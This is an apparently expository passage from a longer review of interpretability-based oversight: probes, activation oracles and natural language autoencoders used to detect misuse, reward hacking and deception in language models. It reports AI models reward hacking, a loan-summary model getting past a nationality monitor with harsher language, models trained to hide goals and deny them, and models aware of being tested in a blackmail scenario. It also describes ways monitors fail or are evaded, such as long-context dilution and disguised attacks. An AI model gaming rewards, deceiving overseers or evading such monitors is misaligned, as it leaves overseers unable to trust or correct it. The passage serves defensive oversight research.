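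A probe gives an overseer one number in answer to one question. A probe for recitation won't help detect a secret message in a cat picture. Probes take little extra computation because the learner has already computed the activations, so a developer can run many of them at once, but someone still has to think of each question. Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher who has worked on deception probes, says that monitoring in general is much harder if you don't know what you are looking for. Decoders that answer open questions about activations are meant to remove this limit, but they have their own problems.

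### Probes for reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as finding the answer key or manipulating the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of multi-step tasks involving tools. It found hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the tasks. Some models copied a solution from memory when told to solve the problem. Others recognised that they were in an evaluation or reasoned about hidden tests. A model could do either and still solve the task honestly, so the rate depends a good deal on what counts as a hack.

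The probe used a difference-in-means direction, which the researchers computed from simple synthetic code examples. To check that the direction didn't just reflect an accidental feature of the code, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. Another described a network that converted aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information for the return trip in a nearly invisible signal. Both passages have little in common with the training examples except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on an accident of the code. They also suggest that the probe could raise a false alarm when a learner warns its user about a badly designed test, since the learner is thinking about cheating then too.

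Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Any such comparison also depends on how hacks are labelled, because some other procedure must identify the ones the text monitor missed.

### Probes for misuse

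Google has put probes into its deployed Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the development work, which used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes classify the user's request rather than the model's conduct. Security experts can label such requests by reading them, so this is close to the best case for a probe.

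A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Each long prompt was a harmful request surrounded by whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens. The probe missed these attacks because averaging diluted their scores. If 100 tokens of attack each score +5 and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack.

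Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average is one remedy, but a probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, because among a million harmless tokens, at least one will probably look bad. The chosen design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
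|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.52% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

The selected probe roughly matches a language model at detecting plain attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does much worse on attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts and conversations. A linear probe tested only on short prompts would have looked usable, and the test would not have revealed the 99% failure.

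### When bad actions are rare

Recall is the share of bad actions that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that do. These two rates don't determine how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how common bad actions are.

Suppose a learner takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are bad, and a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 900 bad actions. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,000 good ones, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 alarms, only about 8% are right. In general, if a share *p* of actions is bad, recall is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

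rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct in this example. If half of all actions were bad, as in the least affected of Goodfire's tests, about 99% of the original probe's flags would be correct.

Automatically penalising every alarm would therefore penalise about 11 good actions for each bad one. Training might still move in the right direction, because a bad action is 90 times as likely to be penalised as a good one. But false alarms are seldom spread evenly. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless questions about security. If a learner's penalties followed a similar pattern, it could learn to avoid legitimate security work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) penalises hacking with a probe whose threshold allows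 a 5% false-alarm rate. That rate may be tolerable where hacking is common, but in the example above it would mean 49,950 false alarms. A learner that trains against a probe may also learn to evade it.

The same probe is more useful for triage, where a slower and more careful overseer examines only the 10,890 flagged actions, about 1% of the total. If the overseer also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it confirms 810 bad actions and mistakes about 100 good ones for bad, so 89% of the actions it judges bad are bad. That figure depends on the mistakes being unrelated, and the second stage can't recover the 100 bad actions that the probe missed.

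Kramár and colleagues built a version of this. Their system uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between, around 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. When setting thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

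A probe that checks every step is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer task. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per step and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of 100-step tasks in which the learner is honest throughout.

### Labels for behaviour people can't judge

A security expert can label requests for an attack because they can recognise them, but an overseer that can't recognise a rewritten novel can't reliably label it. A probe trained on that overseer's labels will tend to reproduce the overseer's mistakes, like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

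Detecting deception has a more basic difficulty, since even someone who sees everything a model wrote may not know whether it was deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

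In one of their cases, a model learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Whether a deception detector should raise an alarm depends on which of these happened, and the summaries look the same either way.

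Researchers often get deceptive examples by telling a model to play a deceptive character, but the model may then only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts something it said elsewhere may still be answering honestly.

These problems affect existing datasets. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, checked a widely used dataset in which a model under pressure gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. An automated reviewer disagreed with the answer key in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The reviewer also makes mistakes, and the researchers are unsure how much this affects published results. But a probe trained on such labels may partly be learning which questions have bad answer keys.

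### Features that only happen to match

Even with perfect labels, a probe may learn something that merely accompanies the property in its training examples. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) includes probes trained to recognise likely text, with no information about truth. They were poor truth detectors overall, but accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. Testing them only on translations would have suggested that they detected truth.

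Negation can reverse a probe's answers. A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they consistently classified true statements as false and false ones as true. One possible explanation is that these layers represent whether the things in a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, but accuracy on the original statements did not show which layers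 would do so.

Larger models don't necessarily remove the problem. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion weights but exceeded 90% accuracy on larger reasoning models. They then found 20 further directions that separated deceptive answers from honest ones in one model, and nearly 100 in others. A probe that fits well uses one of these directions, and the others might behave differently on new data.

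Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which a method could detect some other feature instead of truth. In one, each political statement had a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. The researchers tested whether methods with no labels for the task, or only labels from an easier one, could identify the accurate statements. Nearly all gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. An overseer would be especially vulnerable to this second error, because a learner trained for approval is likely to represent what people agree with.

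### From easy cases to hard ones

A probe, like the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, could learn from cases that people can judge and then score cases that they can't judge. Experiments can test how often this works.

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and trained language models on the easy ones. One of their methods fitted only a linear classifier to the model's activations. The models often did well on hard questions, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies a case closer to a learner that doesn't report what it knows. Its models answered truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and gave wrong answers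 to hard problems when the name was "Bob". A probe trained only on Alice's easy problems could recover much of the truth about Bob's hard ones, and training only on easy problems lowered its accuracy only slightly.

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers, then tested whether it could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights, a strong result given how different the training data was, and 0.67 on one with 8 billion. But the same approach was among those that tracked political leaning instead of accuracy.

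Cooney and colleagues found a sharper drop in accuracy when they moved from models told to lie to models trained to lie. They made 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours. One version assumes that the user is female, mentions this in its written reasoning, and denies it when the user asks. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. The median for an established probe, trained on true and false statements, fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained models. For their own probe, which reads activations while the model answers a question about whether it has just lied, the median fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

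However, the AUROC of both probes fell only to 0.75. They still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Small choices in the fourth step of building a probe can matter as much as the fit. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold error in the released code for an earlier deception study led by Goldowsky-Dill. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged whole responses by their average token score. Correcting the error reduced recall on one test from 96% to 73.2%.

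The strongest evidence for training on easy cases comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. It labels 163,016 transcripts by whether the model states something it has clear reason to consider false. In most of the false cases the transcript shows the error, for example because a tool has just returned a different result, so the labels are easy to produce and fairly reliable, with an estimated error rate of 0.74%. The paper then tests its probes on lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. For example, two models might deny a hidden goal in the same way when only one of them is lying.

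Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the UK study, the researchers' most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.91. This is an improvement on 0.75, though the two studies didn't use identical test cases. But a simpler method had the same median AUROC. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. So on these models, the probe added little to a carefully measured answer from the model itself.

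The probes also generalised to agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. In one set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Results like this may be partly due to training on labelled examples rather than access to activations. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that probes or classifiers based on simple word statistics beat language-model monitors on six of nine tasks. The word-statistics classifiers learn from labelled examples of the task, as probes do, but have no access to activations.

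A probe can also miss a hidden goal if the overseer questions the model only in situations where it doesn't act on that goal. One of the FAR.AI models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, and the probe flags nearly all of those denials as false. When the prompt identifies the user as a free customer, the model behaves normally and still denies the goal, but the probe flags only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when serving free customers, the model may in effect believe it has no such goal.

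In all these tests the experimenters knew the answers, usually because they had planted the hidden goal or false answer themselves. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently check whether probes trained on simple cases will work on strategic deception, and that developers would want evidence before they paused a deployment because of a probe's score. Canavan and colleagues warn that a detector of harms that people can't notice could fail silently, because nobody has the labels that would expose the failure.

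## Can activations be translated into words an overseer can trust?

An overseer who doesn't suspect that a story is a disguised copy won't think to build a probe for recitation. An activation decoder, a language model that takes activations as input and produces ordinary language, would be more flexible. One kind, the activation oracle, answers whatever question the overseer types. Another, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation without needing a question.

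### Activation oracles

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the learner, so it already represents information in much the same way. In December 2025, a team led by Adam Karvonen, with researchers from Anthropic and several other groups, described oracles for four language models.

1. Run the learner on some text, and save its activations at one layer for the tokens of interest.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, one placeholder token (a plain question mark) for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
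3. Let the oracle process the prompt through its second layer, then add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish processing the prompt and write an answer.

If v is the learner's activation and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the third step computes

h<sub>new</sub> = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This rescales v to the length of h, so that neither drowns out the other. For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9).

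Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some came from conversations in which the assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about that behaviour. Others were existing classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions. In the rest, the oracle had to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the tokens whose activations it had received. Any text can supply examples of this last kind without human labels.

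None of this training involved models with secrets, so the researchers tested the oracle on such models. In a task called Taboo, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading activations. On other models, which followed an encoded instruction and concealed it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique. In another task, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training on bad advice. Its descriptions helped an investigating agent identify the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, about as well as a method that needed tuning for each case.

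The oracles matched or beat the best available method on three of four tasks. The exception was the encoded instructions, where having the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is" worked better. The results are impressive because the oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, not the versions with secrets. But an oracle that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little evidence.

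An oracle can also report something true that the learner hasn't inferred. Anthropic gives the example of a learner whose activations represent several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The oracle might draw that conclusion from the same clues, and an overseer would then hold the learner responsible for knowing something it never worked out. A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can only compute a weighted sum of the learner's activations.

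### Natural language autoencoders

Questions can also mislead an oracle. If an overseer asks whether the learner thinks the user is Russian, the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two networks. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description of it, a few hundred tokens long. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its best guess, h′, at the original activation. Training tries to make the average squared distance between them as small as possible:

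L = average of ‖h − h′‖²

In each round of training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, h. The reconstructor turns each description into an h′, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those whose h′ was closest to h. At the same time, the training algorithm adjusts the reconstructor to bring h′ closer to h.

Both networks start as copies of the learner, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Without further training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in this form. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Opus 4.5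 saw only the text, so the verbaliser begins by imitating an outside reader's guesses, rather like a human simulator.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If V is 0.50 and L is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

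### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad description

A false description can still let the reconstructor pick out the right activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "wolf" whenever the learner is reading about a dog. The reconstructor learns to produce the dog activation from "wolf", and the score is excellent. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general form of this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that the score measures whether a text has enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

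*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His decoder's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

The score doesn't require readable English either. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still expect that enough training would produce a code.

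A description can also score well by quoting the learner's input. The reconstructor is made from the learner's own early layers, so if it reads the original text it can recompute something close to the original activation. The overseer would learn nothing that wasn't in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this by keeping descriptions shorter than the texts, but some descriptions still quote whole sentences. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how well quotation alone could score. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, while one of their experimental autoencoders scored about 0.8 with its descriptions.

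They also found that descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. One test checked whether a description named a plausible technique that the learner had used to solve a maths problem without writing out the steps. Another checked whether a description revealed when an old piece of prose was written. Scores on both rose during the first 100 rounds of training, then fell over the next 400, while reconstruction continued to improve.

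Editing the descriptions gives some evidence that they capture information the learner uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at that point. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

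In a less obvious case, a prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the activations, odd answers became more common. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence that the description reflected a reason for the choice, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

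### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. One question was whether the model realised it was being tested, since a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail him in one transcript, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the decoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

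To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. On 186 descriptions that two of them had graded by hand, the grading model agreed with them 97% of the time. They used another grading model to find open statements of suspicion in the transcripts themselves.

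The decoder's output indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. The model never openly mentioned a test on seven of these ten, and it did so in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives some of the rates for the decoder's output. Its output indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

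These rates depend on how the researchers counted. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would have at least one false alarm among their 50 descriptions. The researchers estimated the noise level at about 4%, because the decoder flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming work inside Anthropic. Both transcripts were about designing evaluations, so the decoder may have been picking up the subject of the text. On SWE-bench Verified, the grading model also counted descriptions that showed only recognition of the benchmark's format, which is weaker than a belief that someone is watching.

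In the blackmail evaluation, the decoder also found less awareness than was explicit in the transcripts. Much of the gap arose because 50 random tokens rarely include the few where the model mentions its suspicion. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement showed no sign of it.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers tested whether the decoder's rate changed when the belief should have changed. They compared tests with real use and also ran two other checks.

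- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about chemistry into a message from someone with a puzzling lab result. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.
- They computed a direction in the activations from prompts that told the model it was being tested, and added or subtracted it while the model worked on six evaluations. Adding it raised the decoder's rate on all six, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six.

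Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as the model's belief, so a decoder that recovered exam-like text and inferred that it came from a test would show the same fall. The second experiment avoids this problem because the prompts stayed the same, but it mostly shows that the decoder can detect a concept the researchers put there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the decoder can detect unspoken awareness and that its rates are useful for comparing evaluations. They don't claim that a rate of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

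The most convincing corroboration in the audit came from a different problem, where the decoder's descriptions led to a claim that people could check without the decoder. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

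### An automated auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoders could help find a hidden motive in a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

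An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. It could talk to the model and, depending on the version of the test, use an autoencoder, a sparse feature dictionary or a search of the training data. Without the training data, agents succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for examining activations. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, decoded the activations from its answer, and found a reference to known reward-model biases.

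The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the part containing the fictional study, because they usually found the study almost immediately. It also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. The result depended on the layer too, since the output of an autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not their common cause.

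The researchers built the autoencoder from the misaligned model, so the verbaliser's weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. The verbaliser may have read the motive from the activations, or it may have recognised the habit and filled in the motive from its own knowledge of the study. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use the answer in either case, but an overseer scoring a single action needs to know where the motive came from, because only something in the activations could have influenced that action.

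A sparse feature dictionary, the tool that failed to help in the auditing test, translates activations into a list of concepts. It represents each activation as the sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, and training is meant to make each direction correspond to one concept. People or models then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. A list of concepts leaves less room for invention than a sentence, but it can't include a concept the dictionary lacks. In the test, the dictionary had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Earlier agents had succeeded with a dictionary trained on the documents about the study and failed with one trained on other text. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because the dictionary worked only when its makers already had the incriminating material.

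### Confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders often confabulate, and that more training didn't reduce the rate. In one case, the text was about the records of a Korean dynasty, and the autoencoder's description of the learner's activations named a historical source that the text never mentioned.

Some patterns help a reader judge the claims in a description. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

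These patterns all concern claims about the text, which the researchers could check against the transcript. An overseer wants a decoder mainly for claims about the learner's reasoning, which the transcript can't confirm, and nobody has shown that the patterns hold for those claims. In the example of the plagiarised novel, a description might be right that the learner was recalling an old book but give the wrong title, so the overseer would have good reason to investigate but would check the wrong book.

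### Vague answers and text inversion

Activation oracles also invent details, though their answers are often too vague to contain any. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked one of the released oracles 77 questions about a model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A grading model classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, the oracle discussed the letters of the word BANANA when the problem was about arranging plates.

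A correct answer may also be less informative than it looks, because of what Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. More than half of the oracle's training consisted of reproducing nearby words from activations, so it can reconstruct the text around a token and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. If the learner has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports that the learner is unsure about the topic, the answer doesn't show that the oracle detected any uncertainty.

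To rule this out, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model naturally produced in its reasoning on both versions. The oracle received activations from these phrases, so the words were identical and only the earlier context differed. It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the complete problems.

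The learner may not have detected the gap either, in which case its activations would have contained no sign of it. But that can't explain the false alarms on complete problems. In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept predicting 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 5% of its answers were correct, specific and impossible for a language model to infer from the preceding text. Jakkli and colleagues then changed an earlier reasoning step in 15 problems but kept the words at the tested point the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, it was repeating a keyword from just before that point.

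Text inversion is one way for the oracle to answer without reading the activations, and drawing on its own knowledge as a language model is another. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it whether a Chinese model was hiding information about politically sensitive events, it sometimes revealed more if it received no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends repeating every such test without activations. The paper also reports a clear success. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's writing showed any change.

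### Attempts to improve the decoders

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that some of these failures came from how researchers used the oracles. The oracle tends to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was going along with a user's opinion, its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. This doesn't fully answer the earlier criticism, since Jakkli and colleagues had also measured AUROC on a test of this kind and got 0.60, though from only 20 prompts.

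Bauer and colleagues also changed the training, most effectively by using new questions. Another model split a piece of the learner's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. These questions make text inversion less useful during training. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Training on text the learner had written, instead of web pages, raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. The score reached 0.435 when they combined both changes with activations from five layers and a stronger injection at the placeholders.

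The answers also became more specific, scoring 0.205, up from 0.076. At first this made false details more common, because a specific answer can be wrong in more ways. As the researchers added the other changes, the score for avoiding such errors rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They still describe hallucination as frequent and the gains in capability as marginal. The oracles they trained for particular detection tasks often matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

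An easier remedy is to ask the same question several times. On Taboo, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time when it was given one well-chosen activation. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, those answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases passed. Requiring agreement removes guesses that vary from one attempt to the next, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error, such as suggesting 10 and 12 for every sum.

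Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding natural language autoencoders directly for true claims, using a language model to compare each description with the text and adjust the reward. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For instance, a description of an event at a named university became a description of an academic event, "likely" at a university. Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate without making them much vaguer. But the reward covers only what the grading model can check, so claims about the learner's inner state don't affect it.

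They also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, and it recovered some secret words and artificially added concepts that the single-layer version tended to miss, because these were easier to read in earlier layers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead decodes the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, but it requires a version of the learner from before it had a secret.

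Bazzani and Mossing found that none of their changes improved results on a test especially relevant to an overseer, which checks whether a description reveals that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the learner would have done without the hint.

### Decoders that share the learner's faults

Most tests of activation oracles build the oracle from an ordinary model, then train a separate copy of that model to misbehave. A developer who discovers a fault in a finished model may have no fault-free version from which to build an oracle. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues built oracles from small models that already had an odd habit, either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. The Italian-food oracle detected the submarine habit about as well as an oracle built from an ordinary model, but it rarely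 detected the preference for Italian food. The submarine oracle could detect the food preference but tended to miss the submarine habit. Oracles built from Taboo models were also much worse at finding their own model's secret word.

Fornasiere and colleagues tentatively suggest that the oracle learns to ignore a habit's trace if that trace is in every training activation and no correct answer refers to the habit. The same could happen in an autoencoder, because its reconstructor can learn to add whatever is always present without a description of it. But the autoencoder in Anthropic's auditing test came from the misaligned model and still sometimes named the motive, so this failure isn't inevitable.

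ALBA would be particularly exposed to this problem. The learner's habits form gradually as it trains, and the easiest way to build a decoder that understands its activations is to copy the learner. If the learner already relied on remembered passages in everything it wrote, a decoder copied from it might treat that reliance as normal and leave it out of every description.

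## Does an overseer with access to activations judge behaviour better than one that reads only the transcript?

An overseer gains from a probe or a decoder only if it learns something the transcript didn't show. To measure that gain, researchers can give two overseers the same cases, let only one use the learner's internals, and compare their verdicts with the truth.

### What a fair comparison needs

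For a fair comparison, the overseer that reads only the transcript needs as much preparation as the one that reads activations. A probe learns from labelled examples, while a language model that monitors transcripts often gets only a written question. Suppose an untrained text monitor has an AUROC of 0.80 and a probe has 0.90. If a simple text classifier reaches 0.88 after training on the probe's examples, the activations account for only 0.02 of the 0.10 difference.

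*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) includes this check in its design. It tests whether a probe can predict, just before an AI agent writes its next message, that the message will reveal a secret. The researchers compare the probe with a commercial text monitor and with a classifier based on word statistics, trained on the same labelled cases as the probe. They score all three on identical cases. For each model, they try two versions of the word classifier and report the better one, which favours the text side.

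Comparing the two overseers also requires knowing the right answers without relying on either of them. Researchers often train a model to have a secret and count every denial as a lie. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying may therefore be right. Another way to establish the right answers is to ask the learner the same question many times, with and without some pressure, and see whether its answers change.

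An overseer with access to activations may only be using them to reconstruct the text, as activation oracles often do. The cleanest control is to use the same words in the good and bad cases, so that only the activations differ. If that is impossible, researchers can train a second model on the same examples, give it the transcript but not the learner's weights, and see how close it comes to the overseer's performance.

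### An observer inside the learner's network

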